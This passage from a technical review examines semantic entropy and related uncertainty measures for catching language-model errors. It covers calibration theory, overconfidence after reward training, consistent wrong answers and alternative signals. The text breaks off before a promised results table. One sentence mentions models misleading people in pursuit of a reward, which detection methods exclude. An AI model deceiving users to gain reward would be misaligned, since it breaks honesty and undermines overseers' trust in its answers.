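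The results of Farquhar and colleagues hold up fairly well against this criticism. They graded full sentences with GPT-4, which they found agreed best with people, and their plain entropy baseline corrected for length, so length bias is unlikely to explain the difference of 0.10. A subtler shared bias is possible, because grading and clustering both depend on judging whether two answers mean the same. If both are too strict about detail, the grader marks a full date wrong when the reference gives only the year, and the clustering needlessly separates the date from the year, which then counts as a successful warning. Santilli and colleagues warn about this kind of overlap when one language model does both jobs. The 2024 experiments used GPT-4 for grading and GPT-3.5 for clustering, which are different models from the same developer.

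Ilia and Aziz consider it risky to rely on a grader that worked in someone else's study when choosing a signal for your own system. They found that a small number of human labels was enough to tell good graders from bad ones. Ranking the uncertainty measures takes more labels, because with a hundred answers only large differences can be distinguished from noise.

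## Why should agreement between samples track correctness, and does later training weaken the link?

Agreement between samples is not in itself evidence that an answer is right. A model that answered "Paris" to every question would give perfectly consistent answers and be wrong nearly every time. But agreement helped predict which answers were right in the 2024 experiments, so something about how language models learn must connect agreement to correctness.

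Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that the semantic confidence of a base model should usually be calibrated, so that a meaning shared by 70% of the samples is right about 70% of the time. A base model has learned to predict the next token in a large body of text but has had no further training to follow instructions or please users.

### How miscalibration would raise the training loss

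Pretraining lowers a model's cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p over the training text, where p is the probability that the model gave to the text that actually came next. Suppose that on some group of questions a model has a semantic confidence of 70%, but its top answer is right only 60% of the time. A simple change would lower the loss. On those questions, multiply the probability of every phrasing of the top answer by 6/7, which brings the total down to 60%, and the probability of everything else by 4/3, which brings it up to 40%. The average loss per question changes by

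−0.6 ln(6/7) − 0.4 ln(4/3) = 0.092 − 0.115 = −0.023 nats.

If an overconfident model lowers its confidence in its top answers, its predictions get slightly worse on the questions where that answer was right and improve more on the others. Once confidence equals accuracy, no such change helps. So if training has already made all the easy improvements, the model should be calibrated.

The loss measures how well the model predicts its training text, so the argument links agreement to correctness only as far as that text is accurate. Nakkiran and colleagues say they would not expect calibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions. Calibration is also an average over many questions, so even a perfectly calibrated model will repeat some wrong answers with high confidence.

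### Predicting the meaning before writing the answer

A language model can only change the probabilities of its answers one token at a time, starting with the first. If the top answer to a question is Paris, an answer that starts with "Paris" will almost certainly be in the top cluster, one that starts with "Rome" will not, and one that starts with "It's" could go either way. Let g be the probability that an answer starting with a given token ends up in the top cluster. To lower the top answer from 70% to 60%, the model has to multiply each first token's probability by 1 − 0.357g and then rescale. "Paris" (g = 1) is multiplied by 0.64, "Rome" (g = 0) by 1, and "It's" by 0.75 if its g is 0.7.

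The model can only do this if it can estimate g, which means predicting what its answer will mean before writing it. This doesn't require access to the correct answer. The prediction seems easy for a question about a capital city, but it may be impossible for a maths problem that takes a page of reasoning, because the model would have to predict the result without doing the reasoning.

### Which parts have a proof

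Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model's semantic confidence is perfectly calibrated if and only if no rescaling of this type lowers its loss. The theorem holds for every model and every way of grouping answers, and an approximate version covers models that are nearly calibrated. They also prove that if a model can compute g at every step, the rescaling needs only a small additional circuit. This shows that the improvement is simple to represent, but not that training would produce it.

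The claim that pretraining finds such improvements is a conjecture. A comparison with image classifiers, which are often badly overconfident, gives it some support. Developers of classifiers care about the error rate and often keep training after the loss on new data has started to rise, whereas developers of language models usually stop before then. The argument also assumes that the test questions are similar enough to the training text for it to apply.

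The argument also covers only the largest cluster. Calibrating the probabilities of all meanings at once would take more kinds of adjustment than a model could learn. The theory therefore supports semantic confidence more directly than semantic entropy, which also depends on the smaller clusters.

### Tests on base and instruction-tuned models

The theory predicts that base models will be calibrated when they answer directly, but that reinforcement learning and similar methods can break the calibration, as can reasoning before the answer. Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with half a billion to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from TriviaQA, SimpleQA (factual questions chosen to be hard for GPT models), and two sets of maths problems, GSM8K at school level and OpenMathInstruct-2 mostly at competition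 level. Each prompt contained five examples in one of three styles: a word or phrase, a full sentence, or, for the maths problems, step-by-step reasoning. The models answered each question 50 times at temperature 1.

Nearly all the base models, including those with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a phrase or a sentence. Size made no visible difference, and the calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) did not fall as accuracy rose.

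Many instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated, and most of these were overconfident. Base models that reasoned step by step were underconfident. On GSM8K, their most common final answer was almost always right, but it often had only a small lead over the others. If 60% of the samples for every problem reach the right answer, semantic confidence is 60% and accuracy is 100%, so the calibration error is 40 percentage points. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned step by step were also underconfident on GSM8K, but they were overconfident on the harder problems.

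The base-model result is the strongest evidence for the theory because it held across four model families, and poor calibration in any of them would have counted against the theory. The instruction-tuned models are a weaker test because the theory gives no reason to expect calibration after reward-based training but does not rule it out, so any result would have been consistent with it.

Nakkiran and colleagues separately tested the condition that a model can predict its own answer. For each of five Qwen2.5 base models, they trained a small add-on to state a final answer immediately, giving each answer as often as the model would when responding in full. They tested all three response styles on GSM8K, for a total of 15 cases. As the theory predicts, calibration was poor where the add-on failed to match the model's answers. But the large errors occurred only with step-by-step reasoning and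 when the smallest model answered in sentences, so the correlation adds little to the contrast between direct answers and reasoning.

### Why rewards can narrow the spread of answers

Developers usually turn a base model into an assistant in several stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers using the same loss as in pretraining. Later stages reward answers that people prefer or that a program can verify. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), for example, makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the other.

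Training on rewards can make a model more confident than its accuracy justifies. Suppose a model's top answer has a 60% chance of being right and the only alternative has 40%. Cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model gives the two answers 60% and 40% of the time. If training instead rewards each right answer with one point, that mixture earns 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 points on average, while always giving the top answer earns 0.6, the highest possible average. The model's confidence is then 100%, but its accuracy is still 60%. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, which limits the effect.

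Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B to see which stage of training harms calibration. The base model and the version with supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the one that had also gone through DPO, which was significantly miscalibrated.

### How often all ten answers agree

*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) measures how often a model's samples all fall in one cluster, which leaves the uncertainty score at zero whether the answer is right or wrong. The paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher, who ran compressed models on one Apple computer. Liu drew ten answers to each of 790 TruthfulQA questions from the instruction-tuned Qwen3-14B. All ten fell in one cluster on 40% of the questions when Liu clustered them by comparing spelling, and on 79% when Liu compared sentence embeddings instead.

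Neither method tests whether two answers mean the same thing. The spelling method merges two answers if they share at least 40% of the pairs of adjacent characters that occur in either, so it would merge "1998" with "1999", which share two of three pairs. When Liu used bidirectional entailment on 200 of the questions, only 6% to 9% had a single cluster, compared with 28.5% of the same questions under the spelling method. Liu replies that entailment is too strict for this purpose, because ten answers may all say that swallowed watermelon seeds are harmless and differ only in the details they add. The same problem arose with the BSkyB dates. The objection is fair, but it doesn't show that 40% or 79% is closer to the truth.

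The figures also move in the wrong direction as the similarity threshold rises. Liu reports that the share of single-cluster questions increases from 28% to 55% as the spelling threshold rises from 0.3 to 0.5, and from 60% to 92% as the embedding threshold rises from 0.80 to 0.90. A stricter threshold can only split clusters, so both shares should fall. Either the description or the calculation must contain an error.

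On the questions with one cluster, the AUROC of semantic entropy is 0.5 by definition, because every answer has the same score. Average token entropy did a little better on those questions, with 0.60. Semantic entropy also did badly over the whole set, with an AUROC of 0.55 under the spelling method and 0.54 under the embedding method. With entailment it was 0.50 to 0.51 on the 200 questions, and identical answers cannot explain that failure because more than 90% of those questions had at least two clusters. The choice of TruthfulQA is a more likely cause, since a model may well repeat a popular misconception more consistently than a correct but less familiar answer. Grading probably contributed too, because the Llama model with 3 billion parameters that judged correctness agreed only moderately with labels based on the dataset's reference answers.

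The comparison between training stages is more informative than the headline figures, because any flaw in the clustering applies to every stage. These results come from 200 TruthfulQA questions, with ten answers each, sorted by the spelling method:

| Model | Stage | Questions with one cluster | Average number of clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | base | 1.0% | 9.26 |
| | instruction-tuned | 28.5% | 3.58 |
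| Mistral 7B | base | 0.0% | 9.28 |
| | supervised fine-tuning | 1.5% | 8.63 |
| | with DPO (Zephyr) | 4.0% | 8.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | base | 0.0% | 9.46 |
| | supervised fine-tuning | 0.0% | 9.02 |
| | with DPO and reinforcement learning (Tulu 3) | 0.5% | 9.31 |

Only Qwen3 shows a large change, and its developers did not release the intermediate versions that would show which training stage caused it. Zephyr's 4.0% is eight questions out of 200, and Tulu 3's last stages slightly increased the variety of answers. The size of the effect evidently depends on how a developer trains the model, so one has to measure it for each model. It also depends on answer length. In a test with 50 questions, the share of questions for which Qwen3's answers formed a single cluster fell from 32% to 8% when the limit on answer length rose from 40 to 200 tokens, partly because longer texts are less likely to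 match in spelling.

Nakkiran and colleagues found clear miscalibration in a model with almost the same training history as Zephyr. A model can therefore become overconfident long before all its samples agree.

### Agreement on the final answer after long reasoning

Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, reach a more favourable conclusion about models that have been through these later stages of training. Twelve instruction-tuned or reasoning models wrote 685,000 responses to science and mathematics questions from seven datasets, ranging from school arithmetic to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. (The paper's figure of up to 20 models includes a separate experiment on token probabilities.) Average response length ranged from 286 tokens on the easiest arithmetic problems to 2,403 on GPQA.

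They compared four signals on the same responses:

- **Stated confidence** took only a few values, most of them high, and in instruction-tuned models it had no visible relation to accuracy.
- **P(True)**, in the simpler version without samples, was close to 1 for many models whether the answer was right or wrong.
- **Claim-conditioned probability** estimates at each token how much of the probability is on alternatives that would keep the meaning, and multiplies the results. The product vanishes in long texts. A thousand tokens at 0.99 each give 0.00004.
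- **Answer consistency**, the share of ten responses that reach the same final answer, was the only one of the four that was well calibrated.

The separate experiment fits the idea that later training narrows a model's output. When the models had to choose one letter in a multiple-choice test, most instruction-tuned versions put nearly all the probability on a single letter, while their base versions did not. Mistral's models were an exception. Reasoning models differed by developer. gpt-oss and Magistral also put nearly all the probability on one letter, while Qwen3 and the DeepSeek-R1 models kept it more spread out. Müller and colleagues can only guess at the reason because the developers do not publish their full training methods.

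### Do the findings conflict?

Liu found that agreement barely predicts correctness, while Müller and colleagues found that it is well calibrated. Much of the difference comes from the questions. TruthfulQA selects for errors that many people share, which are the ones a model is most likely to repeat. By contrast, when a model slips in a long calculation, its next attempt will often go wrong somewhere else and produce a different number.

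The way multiple-choice questions were scored also favors answer consistency. Müller and colleagues had the models judge each of the four options separately ten times, and scored each judgment by how many of the ten agreed with it. Three of the four options are wrong, and many of these are easy to reject. A model that rejected every option every time would have perfect consistency and be right in 75% of its judgments.

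Yes-or-no judgments also build a correlation into one of the paper's main measures. If ten judgments split seven to three, the seven get a score of 0.7 and the three get 0.3. One side must be right, so if the majority is right in 60% of such cases, accuracy is 60% at a score of 0.7 and 40% at 0.3. Even if the majority were right 60% of the time whatever its size, from six to four up to unanimous, the correlation between score and accuracy over the ten possible scores would be 0.90. The measure gives every score equal weight, however few responses received it. A model's judgments could therefore be unanimous on 95% of the options and still produce a high correlation from the remaining 5%, so a high correlation does not rule out the narrowing that Liu describes.

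Besides this correlation, Müller and colleagues plotted accuracy against confidence for each model and dataset, and they report that the two were well aligned. The arithmetic questions avoid the problem with yes-or-no judgments because their answers are open numbers. The researchers warn that answer consistency fails when a model repeats the same error, when a question has several valid readings, or when the program groups the answers wrongly, and they limit their claim to structured tasks.

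Müller and colleagues disagree more directly with Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple about GSM8K, a set of maths problems that both groups gave to instruction-tuned models that reasoned step by step. Müller and colleagues present their result as extending the Apple study from short answers to long reasoning, but that study had already tested reasoning on maths problems and found that it broke the calibration.

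Part of the explanation may be that the two studies score different things. The model in the earlier example reaches the right answer in 60% of its samples on every problem. If its wrong answers are scattered, its most common answer is always right but has a consistency of only 0.6, so scoring by that answer makes the model underconfident by 40 points. When each response is scored separately, those with a consistency of 0.6 are all right and those with 0.1 or 0.2 are all wrong. These scores still don't match the accuracy, but they rank every right response above every wrong one, so the correlation is high. A warning depends on the ranking, so this kind of underconfidence does little harm. Overconfidence can do more harm, because when all the samples agree, right and wrong answers get the same score and can't be ranked.

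### Rewarding agreement only among right answers

If rewards can weaken the link between agreement and correctness, a different reward might strengthen it. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) adds a second term to the usual reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model answers each training question eight times. For a right answer, the second term is the share of the other seven answers that agree with it, and for a wrong answer, it is the share that disagree.

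Suppose four of the eight answers are right, three give the same wrong answer, and one gives a different wrong answer. If the two terms have equal weight, each right answer gets a reward of 1 + 3/7 = 1.43, each of the three matching wrong answers gets 5/7 = 0.71, and the isolated wrong answer gets 1. Training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely, so the right answers gain the most and the repeated error loses the most. In the experiments, the weight of the agreement term rose from 0.8 to 1.2 during training.

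The correctness term is essential. When Yu and colleagues trained a Llama model on the agreement term alone, its accuracy fell to about 3% within 2,000 training questions. A model that gets nearly everything wrong can still receive almost the full reward if its answers all differ.

In the main experiments, three instruction-tuned models trained on 10,000 questions from HotpotQA. Yu and colleagues then tested them on other questions from the same set and on three sets they had not trained on, drawing 16 answers per question. For confidence they used e^(−SE), where SE is the discrete semantic entropy. This is 1 when all the answers agree and 0.41 for the six-three-one example. The averages over the four test sets were:

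| Model | Measure | No added training | Correctness reward | Both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | calibration error | 0.173 | 0.186 | 0.108 |
| | AUROC | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | calibration error | 0.259 | 0.258 | 0.111 |
| | AUROC | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Mistral 7B | calibration error | 0.201 | 0.206 | 0.130 |
| | AUROC | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

Rewarding correctness alone barely changed either measure, so this further round of training did not noticeably weaken the link. The result doesn't show what earlier stages did, because the models had already been through instruction tuning. Adding the agreement term improved both measures for all three models. On average, it lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points compared with the correctness reward alone. The difference was larger for Llama on HotpotQA, where accuracy rose from 19% to 27% with both rewards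 and to 31% with the correctness reward alone.

The AUROC is better evidence of success than the calibration error, because the reward isn't designed to produce accurate percentages. It favours right answers that agree and wrong answers that all differ. If 8 of 16 answers are right and the other 8 are all different, the answers fit the pattern that the agreement term rewards, but e^(−SE) is 0.18, while accuracy and semantic confidence are both 50%.

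The training directly shapes agreement between samples, but its gains do not seem to depend on measuring agreement in the same way. Yu and colleagues tried four other ways of turning the samples into a confidence score, three of which compare words instead of meanings. Training with both rewards gave the best result in 23 of 24 comparisons. But all four test sets consist of ordinary questions with short answers, and the reward requires training questions with known answers, so the experiments do not show whether the method would also reduce agreement on the shared misconceptions that TruthfulQA collects.

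## Which wrong answers does it miss?

Semantic entropy misses a wrong answer that the model gives in nearly every sample, because the score is then as low as it would be for a right answer given that consistently. Drawing more samples doesn't help, because most of them will repeat the mistake.

Farquhar and colleagues do not claim to detect these consistent errors, and their *Nature* paper excludes misconceptions learned from training data, systematic failures of reasoning, and cases where a model misleads people in pursuit of a reward. Farquhar repeated the warning in the University of Oxford's press release, *Major research into ‘hallucinating’ generative models advances reliability of artificial intelligence* (2024): "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." He added that the most dangerous failures are confident and systematic. Later researchers have measured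 how often models repeat misconceptions and reasoning mistakes, but the studies below do not test whether models mislead people deliberately.

### How often unanimous answers are wrong

In *Semantic Energy*, Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) looked separately at questions where all of a model's samples fell in one cluster. For Qwen3-8B, 25% of these unanimous answers were wrong on TriviaQA and 44% on Chinese SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions in Chinese. For Baidu's ERNIE-21B-A3B, the figures were 14% and 23%. (These rates follow from the paper's average precision figures, because a score that is always zero has an average precision equal to the share of right answers.) Semantic entropy still had an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.77 over all questions, so it can perform fairly well overall and still miss many errors among the answers that look safest.

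The score does worse on TruthfulQA, whose 817 questions are designed to elicit popular misconceptions. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, drew five answers per question and found a mean semantic entropy of 0.060 for right answers and 0.115 for wrong ones. Both averages are close to zero, since the discrete score is 0.50 when just one of five answers differs in meaning from the rest. The AUROC was 0.58, and it ranged from 0.55 to 0.60 across four models. Liu's results on the same questions were no better.

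Other signals based on a model's output also fail on these questions. Cho and colleagues found that P(True) had an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.95 for Qwen2-7B on three ordinary question sets but only 0.48 on TruthfulQA. Elsewhere the paper gives 0.64 for the same model on TruthfulQA. The questions are therefore a more likely cause than a fault in one method. But TruthfulQA's questions were written to draw out false answers, so these results show how badly the score can do, not how often an ordinary user will meet this kind of error.

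### Confident errors on questions the model can answer

A model can also be consistently wrong about something it gets right when asked differently. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) reports a search for such errors in Mistral, Llama and Gemma models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) extends the search to more prompts.

Both studies first tested whether the model could reliably answer each question. The prompt contained three example questions with answers, followed by the test question. The model generated one answer by always choosing the most likely token and five more at temperature 0.5. A question counted as known if all six answers matched the reference exactly. For the three base models in *HACK*, about two thirds of the TriviaQA questions and a third of the Natural Questions ones counted as known.

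The researchers then asked the models the known questions again with different prompts. One prompt imitated a child with a big school project, and others told the model to be accurate. With these prompts, the models in *HACK* got between 3% and 14% of the known questions wrong. For example, Llama 3.1 8B had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it answered "Arctic fox" when told to be truthful and meticulously accurate.

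Six right answers under one prompt are only indirect evidence of knowledge, so Simhi and colleagues added a check. They calculated the average difference between the model's hidden states for right and wrong answers, and added it to those states while the model answered. This procedure gives the model no new facts. On TriviaQA, it corrected 13% to 21% of errors on known questions, but only 5% to 7% on questions where all six answers had been wrong. The two rates should have been about the same if the label "known" were unrelated to what the model knew.

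Finally, the researchers counted how many of the errors on known questions came with high certainty. They used three measures of certainty, including semantic entropy with ten samples at temperature 1, and set each cut-off where it best separated right answers from wrong ones. In *HACK*, 9% to 43% of the errors were made with high certainty, depending on the model, questions and measure. The earlier study found 10% to 40%. For Mistral 7B, the effect of instruction tuning depended on the measure. With semantic entropy, tuning raised the share of high-certainty errors from 11% to 23% on TriviaQA and from 20% to 31% on Natural Questions. With token probability, it lowered the share on Natural Questions from 40% to 29%.

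These are shares of the errors, which were fairly rare. The base version of Mistral got about 5% of the known TriviaQA questions wrong under realistic prompts, so semantic entropy would have missed an error on roughly 0.6% of them, compared with about 1.8% on Natural Questions. These counts leave out misconceptions, because a model that has learned a falsehood will fail the knowledge test, so the full number of consistent errors must be higher.

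The number of high-certainty errors also depends on the sampling temperature. Simhi and colleagues found more of them when they drew Mistral's samples at 0.5 instead of 1, as expected, since a lower temperature makes the samples more alike. A higher temperature would make the model less consistent in some of its errors, but also in its right answers.

Some of the answers counted as confident errors are probably correct. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* lists six examples, one per model, and two of them look right. Asked who played the mother in *Lost in Space*, one model answered Molly Parker, who played her in the 2018 series. The reference answer is June Lockhart, from the 1965 original. Another model answered "species richness" when asked for the measure of the number of different species in an area. That is the standard term, but the reference answer is "biodiversity".

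Models tend to be confident when they are right, so grading mistakes like these, which mark right answers wrong, inflate the share of errors that seem confident. *HACK* reports a hand check of forty supposed errors, one of which was essentially right. At that rate, 1,000 errors would include 25 right answers. If 150 of the 1,000 count as certain, up to 25 of them, a sixth, could be grading mistakes. With only forty examples checked, the true rate of grading mistakes could be several times higher.

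Confident errors recur under different prompts more often than chance would explain. When Simhi and colleagues measured uncertainty with semantic entropy on Natural Questions, the sets of confident errors from two prompts overlapped by 13% to 27%, compared with 4% to 10% for random sets of errors of the same size. But a correct answer marked wrong because of a bad reference answer would also recur, so the overlap doesn't show how many of these errors are real.

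### Using the scores behind the probabilities

When all the samples agree, any warning of a wrong answer has to come from another source. Ma and colleagues use the logits, the raw scores that a model converts into token probabilities. The conversion replaces each logit z with e^z and divides by the total, which discards their overall level. For example, logits of 10 and 8 give two tokens probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and so do logits of 3 and 1. Earlier work found that logits tend to be higher for inputs that resemble the training data, so the discarded level might indicate how familiar a question is to the model.

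Semantic Energy averages the token logits in each answer, adds up these averages over a cluster of answers that share a meaning, divides by the total number of samples and reverses the sign. Lower energy means more confidence. If the average logit is 20, a cluster with all ten samples has an energy of −20, and one with six of the ten has −12. The score depends on agreement but can still differ between two questions on which all the samples agree.

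| Model | Questions | Semantic entropy, all questions | Semantic Energy, all questions | Semantic Energy, unanimous answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Chinese SimpleQA | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| | TriviaQA | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B | Chinese SimpleQA | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| | TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.66 |

The table shows AUROCs. Semantic entropy always has an AUROC of 0.50 on unanimous answers, so any informative signal would beat it there. A harder test would compare Semantic Energy with the answer's ordinary probability, which also varies among unanimous answers. Ma and colleagues used only semantic entropy as a baseline, so the gain could come from token-level confidence in general rather than from the logits. In Liu's test, average token entropy also did a little better than chance on unanimous answers.

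The training loss depends only on the probabilities, which stay the same when a constant is added to every logit, so training on this loss does not fix the logits' overall level. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that logits behave like energy only because of side effects of how developers initialise and regularise their models. The level may therefore mean different things in different models. People who use a service that returns only text cannot compute the score, because it requires the logits.

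### Asking a second model

A second model may make a different mistake. Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*, tested this idea on computer programs, where it is easier to check for the same meaning than in prose. They ran each program on test inputs and put two programs in the same cluster if all their outputs matched. In their example, Qwen3-8B wrote three programs with the same logical error, so their semantic entropy was zero. GLM4-9B's programs were wrong in a different way, so pooling the two models' programs gave a high score.

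The pooled score is the entropy of the models' averaged cluster probabilities. It equals the models' average entropy plus a term for their disagreement. If two models each give the same answer every time, but their answers differ from each other, their average entropy is zero and the disagreement term is ln 2, or about 0.69. If both models repeat the same wrong answer, the pooled score is zero.

Wei and colleagues drew six programs for each easy problem in LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming tasks, and looked at the problems where at least three of the six were wrong. At least five programs shared the same wrong behaviour on 31% of these problems for GLM4-9B and 49% for Qwen3-8B. With three programs pooled from each model, the figure was 6%. Wei and colleagues also report that pooling made predictions of which programs were correct 53.4% more accurate under a strict limit on accepting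 wrong ones. But when one model is right and the other is wrong, pooling gives the right answer a high uncertainty score.

How well this works depends on whether models share errors, which seems likely if they trained on similar text. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues took questions that two models both knew the answer to, and divided the number both got wrong by the number at least one got wrong. The result was 0.09 to 0.16, which they present as a sign that errors are specific to each model.

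But unrelated errors would overlap even less. If two models each miss 10% of the questions at random, both miss 1% and at least one misses 19%, so the overlap is 1/19, or about 0.05. At 14%, the highest error rate in the study, the overlap by chance would be 0.08. The models therefore share more errors than chance would produce. This is less of a problem than the overlap suggests, because two models can give different wrong answers to the same question, and pooling their answers would expose the difference.

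Learned misconceptions are a bigger worry, and the overlap figures exclude them. A popular falsehood will appear in almost any large collection of web text, so these are the errors models are most likely to share. A second model should help catch mistakes peculiar to one model, but it will probably help much less with widespread myths.

### Rephrasing the question

Rephrasing a question for the same model is simpler than running a second model. Simhi and colleagues changed prompts to cause errors rather than detect them, but their results suggest how many errors rephrasing could reveal. For a single model, the overlap between errors under two kinds of prompt was 0.29 to 0.47. If both prompts cause the same number of errors, 45% to 64% of the errors under one prompt recur under the other, and the remaining 36% to 55% would show up as disagreements between the two answers.

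This estimate favours rephrasing because the test included only questions the model had answered correctly under another prompt. A model that has learned a misconception may repeat it however the user asks. The prompts also changed only the text around the question, so rewording the question itself could have a larger or smaller effect.

### Training a probe on right and wrong answers

A model's hidden states may contain information about correctness that doesn't show in its answers, so accuracy probes might catch consistent errors that semantic entropy probes miss. Cho and colleagues trained accuracy probes on TruthfulQA for 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters and got AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.97.

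For these figures, the model read each question together with a right or wrong answer from the dataset, and the probe classified that answer. The figures therefore do not show that a probe can catch mistakes in answers the model writes itself, a harder case that Cho and colleagues leave to future work.

The probes' performance also depended heavily on their training questions. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA had average AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on three other question sets. Training on several sets raised these to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the instruction-tuned models. Cho and colleagues conclude that the information about correctness is present for every set but takes a different form in each. The probes may instead have learned what TruthfulQA's wrong answers look like, although one still reached 0.93 on paraphrased answers, so it was not relying on exact wording.

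*HACK* is closer to real use because its probes judged answers that the models had written. When a model knew the right answer but confidently gave a wrong one, the probes caught more of these errors than abstaining on low certainty or prompting the model to reflect on its answer did. When Simhi and colleagues added extra confident errors to the training data, the probe beat existing methods by 1% to 5%, though it still missed some of these errors.

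### What a score of zero tells a user

If the score is zero, the model would probably give the same answer again. But a model that gives some other answer 26% of the time will still produce ten matching samples in about 5% of cases.

How often a repeated answer is right depends on the model and the questions. Ma and colleagues examined unanimous answers, which all had an uncertainty score of zero, and found error rates from 14% to 44%. On questions that attract popular misconceptions, a low score is almost no reason to trust the answer.

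To find out how far to trust an uncertainty score of zero, an operator has to grade a sample of unanimous answers to the kind of question its users ask. The sample needs to be fairly large, because if 10 out of 100 such answers are wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 18%.

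## When does it flag answers that are fine?

Semantic entropy can also be high when every sampled answer is acceptable. This can happen when the samples differ in a detail the user doesn't care about, when the question has several right answers or readings, or when the user wants ideas rather than a fact. A system that withholds high-entropy answers will then withhold good ones.

### Differences too small to matter

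In the BSkyB example, the samples split between "1998" and "1 October 1998". Farquhar and colleagues print three samples, two with the full date and one with just the year. Their entropy is 0.64 nats, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two clusters. Although no sample contradicts another, the method labelled the answer a confabulation. Plain entropy over strings did not flag the answer.

Merging answers when only one entails the other, as Farquhar and colleagues did for biographies, would fix this case but would also merge some answers that conflict. Suppose a model first answers "1998", then "1 October 1998" and "3 May 1998". Both dates join the cluster for "1998", because the program compares them only with the cluster's first member. The entropy is then zero even though the dates conflict. No single rule can suit every user, because the day is irrelevant to someone writing a short history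 of British television but may matter to someone checking a contract.

### Several right answers

*The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) contrasts two questions about diabetes. The first is which hormone people with type 1 diabetes lack, and the only right answer is insulin. The second is which medication to take for type 2 diabetes, which has several plausible answers, including metformin, sulfonylureas and DPP-4 inhibitors. A model that knows the subject well may give a different one each time it is asked.

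Uncertainty is aleatoric if it exists because more than one answer is right, and epistemic if it exists because the model lacks knowledge. A warning about errors should respond only to the epistemic part. To separate the two, Tomov and colleagues compare the model's distribution over meanings, p, with a true distribution over right answers, p*. They define total uncertainty as the cross-entropy between them, which splits into two terms:

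−Σ p* log p = H(p*) + KL(p*‖p)

The first term, the entropy of the true distribution, is the aleatoric part. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence Σ p* log(p*/p), is the epistemic part. It is zero if the two distributions match and grows as they move apart. The table applies the formula to three invented cases, assuming that two of the type 2 medications are equally good and that no other answer is right.

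| Model's answers | True distribution | Semantic entropy | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| metformin 50%, sulfonylureas 50% | 50% each | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| insulin 50%, cortisol 50% | insulin 100% | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| metformin 99%, sulfonylureas 1% | 50% each | 0.06 | 0.69 | 1.61 |

The first two cases have the same semantic entropy, but in the first every answer is right and in the second half are wrong.

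If a question has only one right answer, the aleatoric part is zero and the epistemic part is −log of the probability the model gives that answer. Tomov and colleagues prove that high entropy then always means high epistemic uncertainty. For example, a model that spreads its answers evenly over ten meanings gives the right one a probability of at most 10%, so its epistemic uncertainty is at least ln 10, or 2.30. Low entropy doesn't guarantee low epistemic uncertainty, because the model may be confident in a wrong answer, though a model with a low average loss cannot make that mistake often.

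Neither result holds when several answers may be right. Whatever distribution the model has over K answers, epistemic uncertainty is zero if the true distribution matches it. If the only right answer is instead the one the model rates least likely, the model gives it a probability of at most 1/K, so epistemic uncertainty is at least log K. No formula that uses only the model's distribution can distinguish these two cases. Semantic entropy and semantic confidence are both such formulas, and drawing more samples only improves the estimate of the same distribution.

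### How far detection falls

To test the argument, Tomov and colleagues needed questions with known answer distributions. They took questions from two existing datasets and counted how often each right answer appears in English Wikipedia together with the question's key terms, using an entailment model to check that the passage states the fact. For a question asking for the name of one princess in *Frozen*, they found 188 mentions of Elsa and 91 of Anna, or 67% and 33%. The resulting datasets, MAQA* and AmbigQA*, have 468 and 2,553 questions.

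They then tested six models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. Their measure, concordance, is the probability that, of two questions, the one with the higher uncertainty score also has the higher epistemic uncertainty, so 0.5 is chance. Semantic entropy scored 0.73 to 0.91 on TriviaQA, 0.57 to 0.67 on AmbigQA* and 0.52 to 0.59 on MAQA*. Classifiers on hidden states did little better, scoring at most 0.65 on MAQA*. When many answers were about equally common, several measures ranked the questions in reverse.

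These figures exaggerate the problem for a user who needs only one right answer. A model that names Elsa 99% of the time and Anna 1% of the time is never wrong, but its epistemic uncertainty is about 0.9. A model that names Elsa 40% of the time, Anna 20%, and the snowman Olaf 40% is wrong 40% of the time, but its epistemic uncertainty is only about 0.5. The definition also explains some of the reversed rankings, because it treats always giving the same answer to a question with many right answers as a lack of knowledge.

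Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, count any valid answer as correct, which is closer to what a warning needs. They used GPT-5 and human checkers to produce 539 sets of three related questions. The first question has one right answer. The second asks for any one of several, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third lacks a key detail, so nobody could answer it without asking what the user meant. They tested 16 uncertainty measures on five models, including GPT-4.1.

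They report a prediction-rejection ratio, which compares the accuracy gained by withholding the most uncertain answers with the gain from a perfect ranking. It is 0 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. The averages over the five models were:

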